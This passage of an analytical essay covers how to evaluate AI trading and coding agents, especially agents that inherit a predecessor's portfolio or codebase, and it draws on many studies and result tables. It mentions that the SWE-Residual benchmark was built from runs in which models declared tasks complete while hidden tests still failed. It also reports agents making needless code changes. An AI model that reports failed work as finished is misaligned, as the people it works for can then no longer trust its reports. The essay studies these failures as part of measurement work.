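Misdated news can also make a trading agent look more skilled than it is. Many tests on past data match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 counts as known at that day's 16:00 close. Wang tested one rule on the 2026 data, first with calendar dates and then with publication times. The rule buys a share for a day after a headline reports that the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and bets against it after a miss or a cut. With calendar dates and closing prices, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade (a basis point is 0.01%). When it received each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from trades on 178 headlines published after the close, which earned an average of 103.0 basis points under the first method and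 lost 8.3 under the second.

For two of the models, Wang also removed the headlines or swapped them for another company's. Neither change made a measurable difference to returns.

### Ranking agents by selection

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models on the shares in China's CSI 300 index from January 2024 to April 2026. The agents could see only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, with names and dates hidden. Ten models then tried to identify shares from the masked data, and none got more than 3% right on the first guess.

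Their attribution works from holdings. Each day they fit a regression across all the shares, which gives a common return for the whole market, a payoff for each of nine styles, and a remainder $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ for each share $i$. The agent's selection alpha for the day is the sum of those remainders, weighted by what it held:

$$\alpha_t = \sum_i w_{i,t-1}\,\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Exposures can then change every day, which avoids the problem with fixed ones. Brinson attribution also uses holdings, but sorts them by sector. Here are five of the ten models, in percentage points and averaged over several runs:

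| Model | Total | Selection alpha | Styles | Common return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | −0.7 | +29.2 | +41.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +53.3 | −4.7 | +15.5 | +42.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 | +35.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | −14.9 | +11.8 | +40.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | +22.0 | +32.1 |

All ten models gained from the market and from styles, but nine lost on selection. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a ranking by selection alpha "diverges sharply" from one by total return. On their leaderboard, GPT-5.5 ranks second by return and sixth by selection, while Claude Opus 4.7 ranks fourth by return and first by selection.

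The two rankings do differ, but by less than that suggests. The bottom four models are the same, in the same order, on both. The leaderboard uses each model's median run, while the alphas are averages. By average return, GPT-5.5 is only fifth and Claude Opus 4.7 is third, so much of the difference between the rankings comes from comparing medians with averages rather than from skill.

The four models with the lowest selection alpha also traded the most. At the simulator's fees, their trading would have cost roughly 16 to 22 points over the period. If selection alpha includes those costs, as a remainder often does, some of what looks like bad picking was the cost of trading too much.

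### Live contests

A live contest rules out memory and misdated news because the outcomes don't exist yet when the models trade. But each trading day happens only once, so nobody can rerun the contest with another random seed or have next year's model trade live on the days used to rank this year's models.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several contests. In DeepFund, one of nine models made money over 24 trading days in which the American market fell 6.9%. In Alpha Arena, six models traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money, and most lost. NextFund's rankings changed from quarter to quarter, as one would expect if they mostly reflected luck, though changing markets could also cause this.

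Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, ran agents live for two months on two shares and two cryptocurrencies, and saw "genuine reasoning ability" in the results. One agent they highlight gained 40.8% on Tesla, while holding the share throughout would have gained 46.9%. The agent's return was slightly higher for the risk it took, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 against 6.00, but two months of trading one fast-rising share is hardly enough to tell whether the agent was skilled or just owned slightly less Tesla.

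*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) examined two larger fleets of agents that customers had set up. One had 3,505 funded accounts, and the other had 500 to 599 agents, mostly trading with simulated money. The study found no ability to predict price direction in either fleet. In the second, 41% of completed trades made money, compared with 50% for ordinary retail traders on the same exchange.

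### The best case for real skill

The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from Chen and Pu's *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026). From April 2025 to January 2026, they had a leading American model search the web every night and score each of about 1,000 large American companies. A portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring shares, updated daily, gained about 50% while the index gained 26%. Its alpha after adjusting for six factors was 0.184% a day, or about 46% a year, with a t-statistic of 2.46.

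This result is serious because Chen and Pu collected every score before the market opened, so the model couldn't have benefited from hindsight or memory. It doesn't contradict Wang's result, since Chen and Pu's model could look up information freely and choose among far more shares.

The estimate of that alpha is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.04% to 0.33% a day, or 9% to 83% a year. The effect faded quickly beyond the top 20 shares, and the lowest-scoring shares did no worse than the market. Over all shares, the scores had essentially no correlation with the next day's return. The edge appeared only among the top-ranked shares, over nine months of a rising market, so it might be real or might be luck. Testing the same rule over a second period would help to settle this.

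Trading costs matter a lot for portfolios that change daily. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), portfolios based on AI agents' stock-picking signals beat their market by 6.6% to 10.1% a year before costs, but after costs they ranged from 0.5% behind it to 1.7% ahead. Chen and Pu, however, estimate their portfolio's costs at less than a tenth of its alpha.

Even a real edge may not belong to the agent alone. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) found that language models could outperform the market when people guided and supervised them, in which case those people deserve some of the credit.

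### How many runs and how many years?

In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model over the same period but with different random seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average. If results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gap between two runs is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $1.13\sigma$. So $\sigma$ is about 4.6 points.

Suppose an owner runs two agents $n$ times each. The difference between their average returns has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For a 2-point difference to be two standard errors,

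$$2 = 2 \times 4.6 \times \sqrt{2/n}, \qquad n = 2 \times 4.6^2 \approx 42$$

Each agent therefore needs about 42 runs. Even then, if one agent really is 2 points better, the measured gap will be less than 2 points about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the owner needs about 86 runs of each agent.

Repeated runs average out the agent's own randomness, but not the luck of the period. All 42 runs cover the same year, so an agent that favors drug companies, for example, will look good in every run if drug companies happened to do well that year. The regression removes this effect only for the factors it includes.

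Counting individual trades doesn't solve the problem either, because trades on the same day are affected by the same market moves. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Because a margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, their positions were equivalent to only about a sixth as many independent observations.

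A manager with one real account can't be rerun, so judging its skill takes years of returns. The usual measure is the information ratio, which is average active return divided by its year-to-year variability. After $T$ years, a manager's average active return is expected to be the information ratio times $\sqrt{T}$ standard errors above zero. A manager with an average active return of 2 points a year and a variability of 4 points has a ratio of 0.5, and would need 16 years to reach two standard errors. An AI manager like Claudius, whose model changed twice in one experiment, is unlikely to stay the same for anywhere near that long.

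### Starting from someone else's portfolio

Wang's agents and those of Zhu and colleagues started with cash, so any exposure in their portfolios came from the agent or whoever instructed it. When an agent takes over an existing portfolio, the exposures on the first day come from its predecessor.

The regression needs only a small change. The evaluator calculates the frozen portfolio's return each day, subtracts it from the successor's, and fits the difference to the same factors $f_k$:

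$$r^{S}_t - r^{F}_t = \alpha_\Delta + \sum_k \Delta\beta_k\, f_{k,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

Each $\Delta\beta_k$ is the exposure the successor added or removed, and $\alpha_\Delta$ is what its changes earned beyond that. In the portfolio example, again with the market factor alone:

| | Return above riskless | From market exposure | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | +4.0 | +3.9 | +0.1 |
| Frozen portfolio | +7.0 | +3.0 | +4.0 |
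| Difference | −3.0 | +0.9 | −3.9 |

The agent inherited a portfolio that would have had an alpha of 4 that year, and its swap lost nearly all of that alpha. An ordinary regression makes the agent look harmless because it gives the agent an alpha of about zero.

A successor that rebuilds the portfolio over several months has no single $\Delta\beta_k$, so the daily method of Zhu and colleagues would suit it better. The evaluator would apply it to both portfolios and subtract the results. In the random-choice test, each random version should start with the inherited shares and randomize only the successor's purchases, so that the successor doesn't get credit for its predecessor's picks.

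Starting from the same holdings also makes repeated runs less noisy. Suppose two runs keep 70% of the inherited portfolio and differ only in the other 30%. If that part is as unpredictable as before, $\sigma$ falls from 4.6 to about 1.4 points, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 4 runs per agent instead of 42. But a 2-point difference is much harder to achieve, because it has to come from only 30% of the portfolio.

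The changes a successor makes to a portfolio's exposures aren't always its own decision. When Wang added an instruction to hold 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, GPT-5.6 Luna's share of money in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points. In the second fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, customers set a risk slider, and each step up raised leverage (the size of a position relative to the money behind it) by 0.425. An evaluator should attribute changes like these to the owner.

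No published study seems to have given AI agents a portfolio that someone else built and then separated exposure from alpha in this way. Barton and colleagues came fairly close. They replayed 416 situations from real trading with three models, so that every model faced the same starting point, and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions. They don't say whether the situations included open positions, and replaying a decision doesn't test how a model would manage the consequences over a year.

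*Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) compares an AI system's paper account with two index funds and with the system's own initial basket of shares, which serves as something like a frozen portfolio. The account finished ahead of all three. But the system had chosen the basket itself, so comparing the account with the basket measures how well the system revised its own choices.

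## How does an inherited codebase change a coding agent's results?

The trading studies started their agents in cash, but coding researchers can go further because they can copy a repository as often as they like. They give the same agent the same request twice, once from a clean start $S_0$ and once from the state $S_r$ that a predecessor left, and judge both runs with the same hidden tests. The inheritance then costs agent $A$

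$$\text{fall} = \mathbb{E}[y_A(S_0)] - \mathbb{E}[y_A(S_r)]$$

where $y_A$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Both terms contain the same request, so its difficulty cancels.

A low score on an inherited codebase is hard to interpret without a clean start to compare it with. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six combinations of model and software that took over real projects midway, and only 11 of 222 runs delivered everything the new request required. Because the study had no clean-start comparison, it can't show whether the inherited projects were hard to work in or the requests would have been hard anywhere.

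### Work that looks finished

SWE-Residual, the benchmark that Li and colleagues released in October 2026, contains 198 inherited starting states. They built them in four stages:

1. Three inexpensive models attempted tasks from two existing benchmarks. DeepSWE's tasks involve code repositories, while Terminal-Bench's involve whole machines, including installed software and running programs. Each attempt could take up to eight hours.
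2. An automatic filter kept an attempt only if the model had declared the task complete, the hidden tests failed and something had changed. It dropped duplicates and technical breakdowns.
3. Two people checked that the work was a coherent attempt, and that the request and the hidden tests asked for the same thing.
4. The researchers rebuilt each state and checked that it was usable and still failed. Nine of the 207 remaining candidates dropped out here.

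The result was 165 repositories from 90 tasks and 33 machines from 21 tasks. The successor receives only the original request, with no mention of a predecessor's attempt, although in a repository the earlier work is visible as uncommitted changes.

| Agent | Repositories: clean start | Inherited | Fall | Machines: clean start | Inherited | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 52.2 | 47.6% | 14.3% | 33.3 |
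| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 53.5 | 38.1% | 14.3% | 23.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 32.0 | 71.4% | 36.5% | 34.9 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 44.8 | 42.9% | 20.6% | 22.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 20.6 | 33.3% | 12.7% | 20.6 |

All five agents did worse with inherited work than from a clean start, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on repositories and by 20.6 to 34.9 on machines. Rankings on repositories also changed. GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 points from a clean start but trailed it by 15.2 with inherited work. With 90 repository tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a reversal this large probably isn't chance. The machine results are much less precise because there are only 21 tasks, and a single task changes the success rate by almost 5 points.

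The fall can also be read as the agent's contribution, at least on repositories. An agent there could discard the inherited changes with a command or two and start again with nearly its whole budget, so the clean-start rate is a fair estimate of how often starting again would have succeeded. Gemini-3.8-Flash contributed −52.2 points compared with starting again, and +20.0 points compared with leaving the code untouched, which always fails in this benchmark. The first comparison is less fair on a machine full of installed software and running programs, where starting again takes more work.

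Li and colleagues also found that three agents failed 63.4% to 79.0% of the time from inherited work on repository tasks that an agent had solved from a clean start. Some of these failures would have happened without inheritance, because choosing tasks by a past success introduces regression to the mean. The agent from the earlier rescue example, which succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, would fail a quarter of the tasks it had solved if it retried them from a clean start. The falls in the table don't have this problem, because they include every task.

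### Acceptance bias

The agents passed 72.8% to 88.4% of the tests that the inherited repositories failed when they started from scratch, but only 14.4% to 47.7% when they continued from the inherited work. In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the start. Li and colleagues call this pattern acceptance bias. The agent infers the remaining work from the inherited code when it should go back to the request.

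The best evidence for this comes from files that the correct solution changes but the predecessor didn't. From a clean start, between 40.5% and 47.9% of runs changed at least one such file, depending on the agent. From inherited work, the share was only 6.7% to 15.0%. The agents opened at least one in 37.6% to 64.0% of the inherited runs, so they often opened such files without changing any. Every agent inspected its predecessor's changes, and none ever discarded them all.

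Runs that kept more of the predecessor's lines also succeeded less often, by 14.0 to 22.7 points for the three agents compared. This is weaker evidence because a successful repair usually replaces some lines, so keeping fewer of them may be a result of success as much as a cause.

Acceptance doesn't explain every failure. In 11 of 30 sampled failures, GPT-6-Sol identified a defect in the inherited work and tried to repair it, while three other agents did so in at most 2 of 30. It still fell by 32.0 points on repositories. Repair seems to be hard even when somebody points out the problem. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, told agents which stated requirements their work had failed to meet, and only 15.4% of failed stages recovered within two revisions. (Those stages may have been unusually hard to begin with, and the agents were revising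 their own work.)

### Scoring the repair

The share of hidden tests passed is a poor measure of a successor agent's work because the median inherited repository already passes 98.4% of them. Subtracting the starting score removes credit for tests that already passed, but it makes real repairs look tiny. For example, if the repository starts by passing 246 of 250 tests, a successor that gets one of the four failing tests to pass gains only 0.4 percentage points.

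Counting only the tests that were failing at the handover works better. The idle successor then scores 0% and the other scores 25%. The evaluator separately reports any tests the successor broke. In the failed runs on repositories, agents repaired between 10.4% and 20.1% of the initially failing tests and broke almost none of the others. The share of tests repaired still doesn't measure the amount of work done, because a single failing test can represent a whole missing feature. Complete success is a safer headline figure, with the repaired share reported beside it.

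Separate checks can overstate an agent's success in the same way. All the projects that Wang and colleagues handed over could already be built and passed the checks on what earlier requests had established. In one experiment, the agents received a correct statement of the requirements, and 96.4% of runs passed the build check and 91.0% passed the check on earlier work. An untouched project would have passed both. Only 9.0% of runs passed the test of the change that the user had asked for.

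### When the right change is no change

SWE-Residual contains only unfinished work, so a successor that leaves the code alone always fails. FixedBench tests the opposite case, where leaving the program unchanged is always correct. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, took 200 real bug reports and applied the correct fix before the agent started. The agent could add tests or comments, but five models changed the program itself in 35% to 65% of cases. Such an edit counts as a failure even if it breaks nothing, so these figures measure needless changes, not damage.

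The researchers also prepared 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already applied a wrong fix. This is another paired start. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.7% of these tasks with the wrong fix in place and 27.3% from the original code, while GPT-5.4 mini solved 5.3% and 24.4%. Putting the two experiments side by side shows how often each agent left the program alone:

| | Correct fix already there | Wrong fix already there |
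|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to check first | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, told to check first | 88.5% | 93.6% |

A good successor would have a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second. These agents left wrong code alone at least as often as correct code. The two columns cover different sets of tasks, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that the agents could tell correct code from wrong code. In the last two rows, the agents were told to reproduce the bug first and to change nothing if it was gone. This made both agents less likely to edit, whether or not an edit was needed.

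For Claude Sonnet 4.6, permission to leave the code unchanged seems to have mattered more than checking whether the bug was still there. When told only to reproduce the bug and then fix it, the agent recognised in 79.5% of cases that the bug was gone, almost as often as with the fuller instruction (81.0%), but it left the code alone in only 65.5% of cases.

An agent that never edits anything would therefore get a perfect score on FixedBench and zero on SWE-Residual. A fair test of a successor would mix finished and unfinished work without labelling it, in roughly the proportions the owner expects. If 80 out of 100 inherited jobs are finished, a successor that accepts them all unchanged gets 80 right, which might be better than redoing every job. SWE-Residual includes only states where the predecessor was wrong, so it can't measure how much accepting inherited work hurts results in an ordinary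 mixture.

### An agent's own earlier work

An agent that maintains a project for months mostly inherits its own earlier changes. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much this hurts its later results. The paper's benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, each made of three successive changes from the project's real history. The agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. Every attempt begins in a new session, so only the code carries over.

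If a test from step 1 fails after step 3, the agent may have broken something, or the project's developers may have changed how the program should behave. Pan and colleagues rule out the second explanation by applying the developers' three patches in order before any agent starts. After each patch, the tests for that step and all earlier steps must pass. The researchers retire any test whose expected behaviour a later patch deliberately changes. This shows that all three steps can be completed without breaking the earlier ones, so if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's own work during the episode must be the cause. To find out which step caused the failure, an evaluator has to compare the test results from one step to the next.

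An agent can be responsible for a failure caused by code it didn't write, so checking who wrote the faulty lines, though simpler, can give the wrong answer. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026) examined 95 silent failures by agents repairing security holes. In 73 of them the weakness was in code inherited from the original file, and in 19 it was in code the agent had introduced. Blaming the original author for all 73 would excuse the agent from the repairs it was assigned, much as comparing a fund manager's results with a frozen portfolio would excuse the manager for keeping a bad share.

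Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems with two models each, for a total of 1,996 later steps:

| Agent's own code at the start of the step | Steps | All tests pass, from developers' history | All tests pass, from own history | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
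| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |

Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks when they worked from their own earlier code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The gap was 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass. Each setting ran only once per step, but the first step provides a check on noise because both versions start from identical code. At that step, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

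Both gaps come almost entirely from code that was already failing earlier tests. Weighted by the number of steps, those cases account for about nine tenths of the 5.6-point gap and slightly more than all of the 14.0-point gap. When the agent's own code passed every earlier test, the 14-point gap disappeared. Excluding the few steps whose task the agent had already solved by accident did not bring it back (+2.7 points, interval −0.5 to +6.1).

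Part of the 14.0 gap comes from how failures are counted. A test that fails after step 1 also counts against steps 2 and 3 until someone repairs the code, so one mistake can make an agent fail three steps. The agents also couldn't see the earlier tests. In a real project, those tests are usually in the repository and an agent can run them, which might make the gap smaller.

The new-task figures avoid the double counting and still show a loss of 7.6 points where earlier tests were failing. One case suggests why. An agent was adding a function to read a list of code changes from a string, and it split the string into lines in a way that lost the line endings. In the next task, it had to make a related part of the program accept strings, and it found its own faulty method and copied it. The same agent got the second task right when it started from the developers' version.

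The loss on new tasks grew from 4.0 points at the second step to 7.2 at the third. It is unclear whether the loss would keep growing, because these episodes stop at three steps and a codebase may go through hundreds of changes.

### Is agents' code harder to build on?

Pan and colleagues conclude that agent-written code that passes all earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' own. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this in a differently designed experiment, reported in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed the bodies of some functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. Each agent then attempted the same follow-up task on its own version and on the original human one.

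Coding agents succeeded less often on code that an agent had rewritten than on the human version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13.1 points. The simple average over all 16 is a loss of about 4 points, but it gives one benchmark with only 16 tasks per model the same weight as the other three. Standard measures of the rewritten code's length and complexity didn't explain the difference, but changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors explained some of it. When agents succeeded on only one of the two versions, such a change multiplied the odds that it was the human version by 1.83.

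The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. For code that passed all earlier tests, SWE-Maintain estimated a loss of 1.4 points on the new task alone, with an interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 1.1. An average loss of 2 or 3 points would be compatible with both studies.

SWE-Maintain also describes code that passed its tests but was harder to build on. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers had defined some old names once for the whole file, whereas the agent rewrote only the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that step and the next. The project later added code that relied on the file-wide definitions, and when the agent then had to make an unrelated change, 8 of 10 tests failed.

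The agent's solution wasn't necessarily worse. The people who wrote the later code were building on the developers' version, and they would presumably have written code to fit the agent's version if they had been working with that instead. Any benchmark that takes its later tasks from a project's real history favors the developers' code in this way. In SWE-Maintain, 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched interfaces. But the loss on new tasks was still 4.4 points where the inherited code ran but gave wrong answers, so this bias can't fully explain the loss.

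*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger fall. Across seven models, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the correct earlier fixes were in place and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work. Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the bugs. They kept a chain of bugs only if a trial model had solved more than half of them with the correct earlier fixes in place, and did not check how the model did when building on its own work. They also required the bugs in a chain to overlap in the code they touched, so earlier mistakes were more likely to affect later fixes. In one chain, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug it was fixing. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight tests for that bug failed.

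Evidence from everyday projects is harder to interpret because there is no human version of the same change to compare with. According to *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026), files written by agents are changed less often than files written by people, and people do about 83% of the maintenance on the agent-written files. The agents' code might be stable, but the study couldn't rule out that few people use it or that developers avoid code they find hard to understand.

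Results of this kind also depend on whether the analysis treats each line of code as independent evidence. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measured how long 854,139 lines in 215 repositories lasted before being modified. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that code from Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, was modified sooner than human code. But lines in the same repository tend to change together, just as trades on the same day tend to gain or lose money together. After accounting for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still found a difference. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code under almost every method.

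### Does it matter whose work it is?

SWE-Maintain and ChainSWE have an agent continue from its own earlier work, while SWE-Residual has it continue from another model's, which is closer to a real takeover. The drops aren't comparable across these benchmarks because the tasks and selection rules differ. SWE-Residual includes predecessors from the same model families as two of the successors. GLM-5.3-Flash fell by 30.5 points on work left by a GLM model, compared with 45.6 and 47.0 on work by the other two predecessors. Qwen-3.8-Flash fell by 19.3 points on a Qwen model's work, and by 19.0 and 30.6 on the others'. These results show no clear effect of sharing a model family, and the tasks differ by predecessor. A proper test would have two successors each take over from the same two predecessors on the same tasks, using the two-by-two layout from the shop example.

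The predecessor's ability makes a clearer difference. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, interrupted agents midway and let another model continue. In one version the successor received the edited files and no record of how they came about. (Records and notes can change the outcome a good deal.)

| Successor and predecessor | From a fresh start | From the predecessor's edits |
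|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 after the weaker Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol after the weaker Luna | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 after the stronger Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna after the stronger Sol | 63.6% | 75.4% |

Strong models lost 4 to 7 points when they inherited work from weak ones, and weak models gained 6 to 12 when they inherited from strong ones. The losses are far smaller than SWE-Residual's, perhaps because Ganz and colleagues didn't select work that had already failed and nobody had declared the work finished. A successor's success rate therefore partly reflects the model it took over from, even when the successor isn't told which model that was.

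### Defects that surface later

All these comparisons rely on hidden tests, so they miss any defect that no test covers. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 real changes that had passed review and later turned out to contain a defect. The median time until the repair was 88 days. They gave eleven models the original tasks, then ran one set of tests for the task and another for the defect found later. On average, the models passed the task tests in 60.7% of cases but passed both sets in only 14.8%.

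This shows how much an evaluation can miss if it ends when the task's own tests pass. It doesn't show that agents are more careless than people, because the researchers chose each task because the human developer had missed the defect, so the original changes would score zero. The models succeeded in 91.2% of cases when they were given a description of the defect, so they were capable of preventing most of these defects. After a handover, a defect like this could easily surface once the agent that introduced it has been replaced, and its successor would inherit both the defect and the bug report.

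## How much depends on what the predecessor passes on?

A successor inherits information as well as work. In the portfolio example, the agent's swap of half of A for C cost 3. If the predecessor had written a memo explaining why A was likely to rise, and nobody passed it on, part of that loss would be due to the missing memo rather than to poor judgement. The contribution formula can't separate these causes, because both of its terms share the inherited position $s$, which includes the records. To measure how much the records matter, an evaluator has to hand over the same work with different records, which is easy when the agent is software.

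### The same files with four kinds of record

*Handoff Debt* takes its name from the effort a successor spends rediscovering what its predecessor did. A Qwen model started 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with hidden tests. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result and, in the 31 tasks where this happened, after its first edit following a failed test. At each of the resulting 181 points, they tested the successor with the same files but four different handoffs. It received either no record, the full log of the predecessor's work, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fixed fields for things like the latest test result and remaining doubts. In all four cases, they warned the successor that a previous agent had worked on the task and might have solved it, partly solved it or got it wrong.

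The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the median number of steps (actions and tool results) in brackets.

| Successor | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% (99) | 52.5% (41) | 51.4% (53) | 50.8% (55) |
| Gemma | 42.5% (49) | 49.2% (21) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (39) |
| Devstral | 34.3% (175) | 49.2% (73) | 43.6% (123) | 44.8% (125) |

Records cut the successor's effort by 20 to 59%. The gains in tasks solved were less consistent. The full log helped all three successors, but the improvement from either kind of notes was statistically significant only for Devstral. The margins of error are probably a little too narrow, because they were calculated as if up to three interruptions of the same task were independent.

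The step counts also leave out the work of writing the notes. Someone has to do that work no matter whose record includes it, just as someone has to pay changeover costs in finance.

Records seemed to matter most after a failed test, when the files alone can't show what the predecessor had tried or why. At those points, the full log raised Devstral's successes from 6 to 12 out of 31. Short notes sometimes left out important details. In one task, the structured notes didn't make clear whether the predecessor's tests had passed, and Qwen failed with them but succeeded with the log or the summary. But in another task, the structured notes named the bug and the relevant test, and the agent succeeded only with those notes.

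### Doing nothing would have scored 34%

At 61 of the 181 points, the files already passed the hidden tests, so a successor that changed nothing would have solved 61 tasks, or 33.7%. Devstral solved 62 when it received only the files.

It didn't get there by leaving the files alone, as its results for each kind of starting point show:

| Record | Unfinished (110) | Already solved (61) | Previously working feature broken (10) | Total |
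|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 47 | 0 | 62 |
| Full log | 27 | 58 | 4 | 89 |
| Summary | 18 | 60 | 1 | 79 |
| Structured notes | 23 | 57 | 1 | 81 |
| (Successor does nothing) | 0 | 61 | 0 | 61 |

Without a record, Devstral completed 15 unfinished tasks and broke 14 finished ones. The summary raised its total by 17, but 13 came from not breaking finished work and only 3 from completing unfinished work. The overall rise of 9.4 percentage points is therefore of very little use to an owner who wants an agent to finish things.

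On the unfinished tasks, the three successors solved between 13.6% and 23.6% without a record, and between 23.6% and 28.2% with the record that worked best for each. Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of notes than with none. Most of these tasks stayed unfinished whatever the record, and without clean-start results for the same tasks, it is unclear whether the inherited edits got in the way or the tasks were too hard for these models.

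### Continuing or starting again

Ganz and colleagues do have a clean start to compare with. They switched between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one partway through SWE-bench Verified tasks. The successor always kept the edited files. With them it received the full transcript, a summary by the predecessor, a summary it wrote itself after reading the transcript, or only a sentence saying that a previous agent had worked on the task. These are the results when the strong model took over, with the average cost per task:

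| | Claude pair: solved | Cost | GPT pair: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Takeover with full transcript | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Takeover with predecessor's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Takeover with successor's summary | 69.6% | $0.98 | 68.8% | $0.43 |
| Takeover with edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
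| Discard everything and restart | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

They measure a rescue by how much of the gap between the two models it closes. If $R$ is the share of tasks solved,

$$\text{quality recovery} = 100 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{weak}}}{R_{\text{strong}} - R_{\text{weak}}}$$

A score of 0 means the result was no better than if the weak model had finished the work, and 100 means it was as good as if the strong model had done the work from the start. For the Claude pair with the full transcript, the averages in the table give (69.2 − 60.7)/(79.2 − 60.7), or 46%. (Ganz and colleagues report 47% because they calculate the ratio at each of seven switch points and average the results.) For the GPT pair, the score was 36%.

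The last row is a restart control. Ganz and colleagues took the strong model's results from a clean start and added what the weak model had spent before the switch, rather than running the control separately. This is reasonable because discarding both the edits and the transcript returns the task to its original state.

In the Claude pair, the strong model solved 69.2% of tasks at $1.61 each when it continued from the full transcript, and 79.2% at $0.90 each when it discarded the predecessor's work and restarted. Much of the extra cost came from processing the long transcript at every step, which made each step 2.2 times as expensive as with the predecessor's summary.

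The strong Claude model also cost more and solved fewer tasks when it continued from its own summary than when it restarted. In the remaining comparisons, restarting solved more tasks but cost more. With the predecessor's summary, the strong Claude model cost 15 cents less per task than after a restart but solved 7.4 percentage points fewer tasks, so restarting costs about $2 for each extra task solved. For the GPT pair, restarting instead of continuing from the full transcript costs about 93 cents per extra task solved. An owner with valuable tasks would restart in both cases.

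When a weak model took over from a strong one, it solved more tasks if it also received the transcript. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 60.9% of tasks with only Opus 4.7's edits and 65.6% with the transcript as well. For the GPT pair, the transcript raised the figure from 75.4% to 81.0%. These gains were about 5 points, whereas strong successors scored between 3 and 12 points lower when they received a weaker predecessor's transcript.

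Half-finished code may also be unusually bad to inherit. In conversations where a user reveals the requirements one message at a time, the strong Claude model recovered 86% of the quality gap after taking over, partly because no predecessor could have solved the task before the last message arrived. In web research, the strong GPT model recovered 96% and needed about three fewer steps than after a restart, though taking over still cost more.

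### Which tasks reach the handover?

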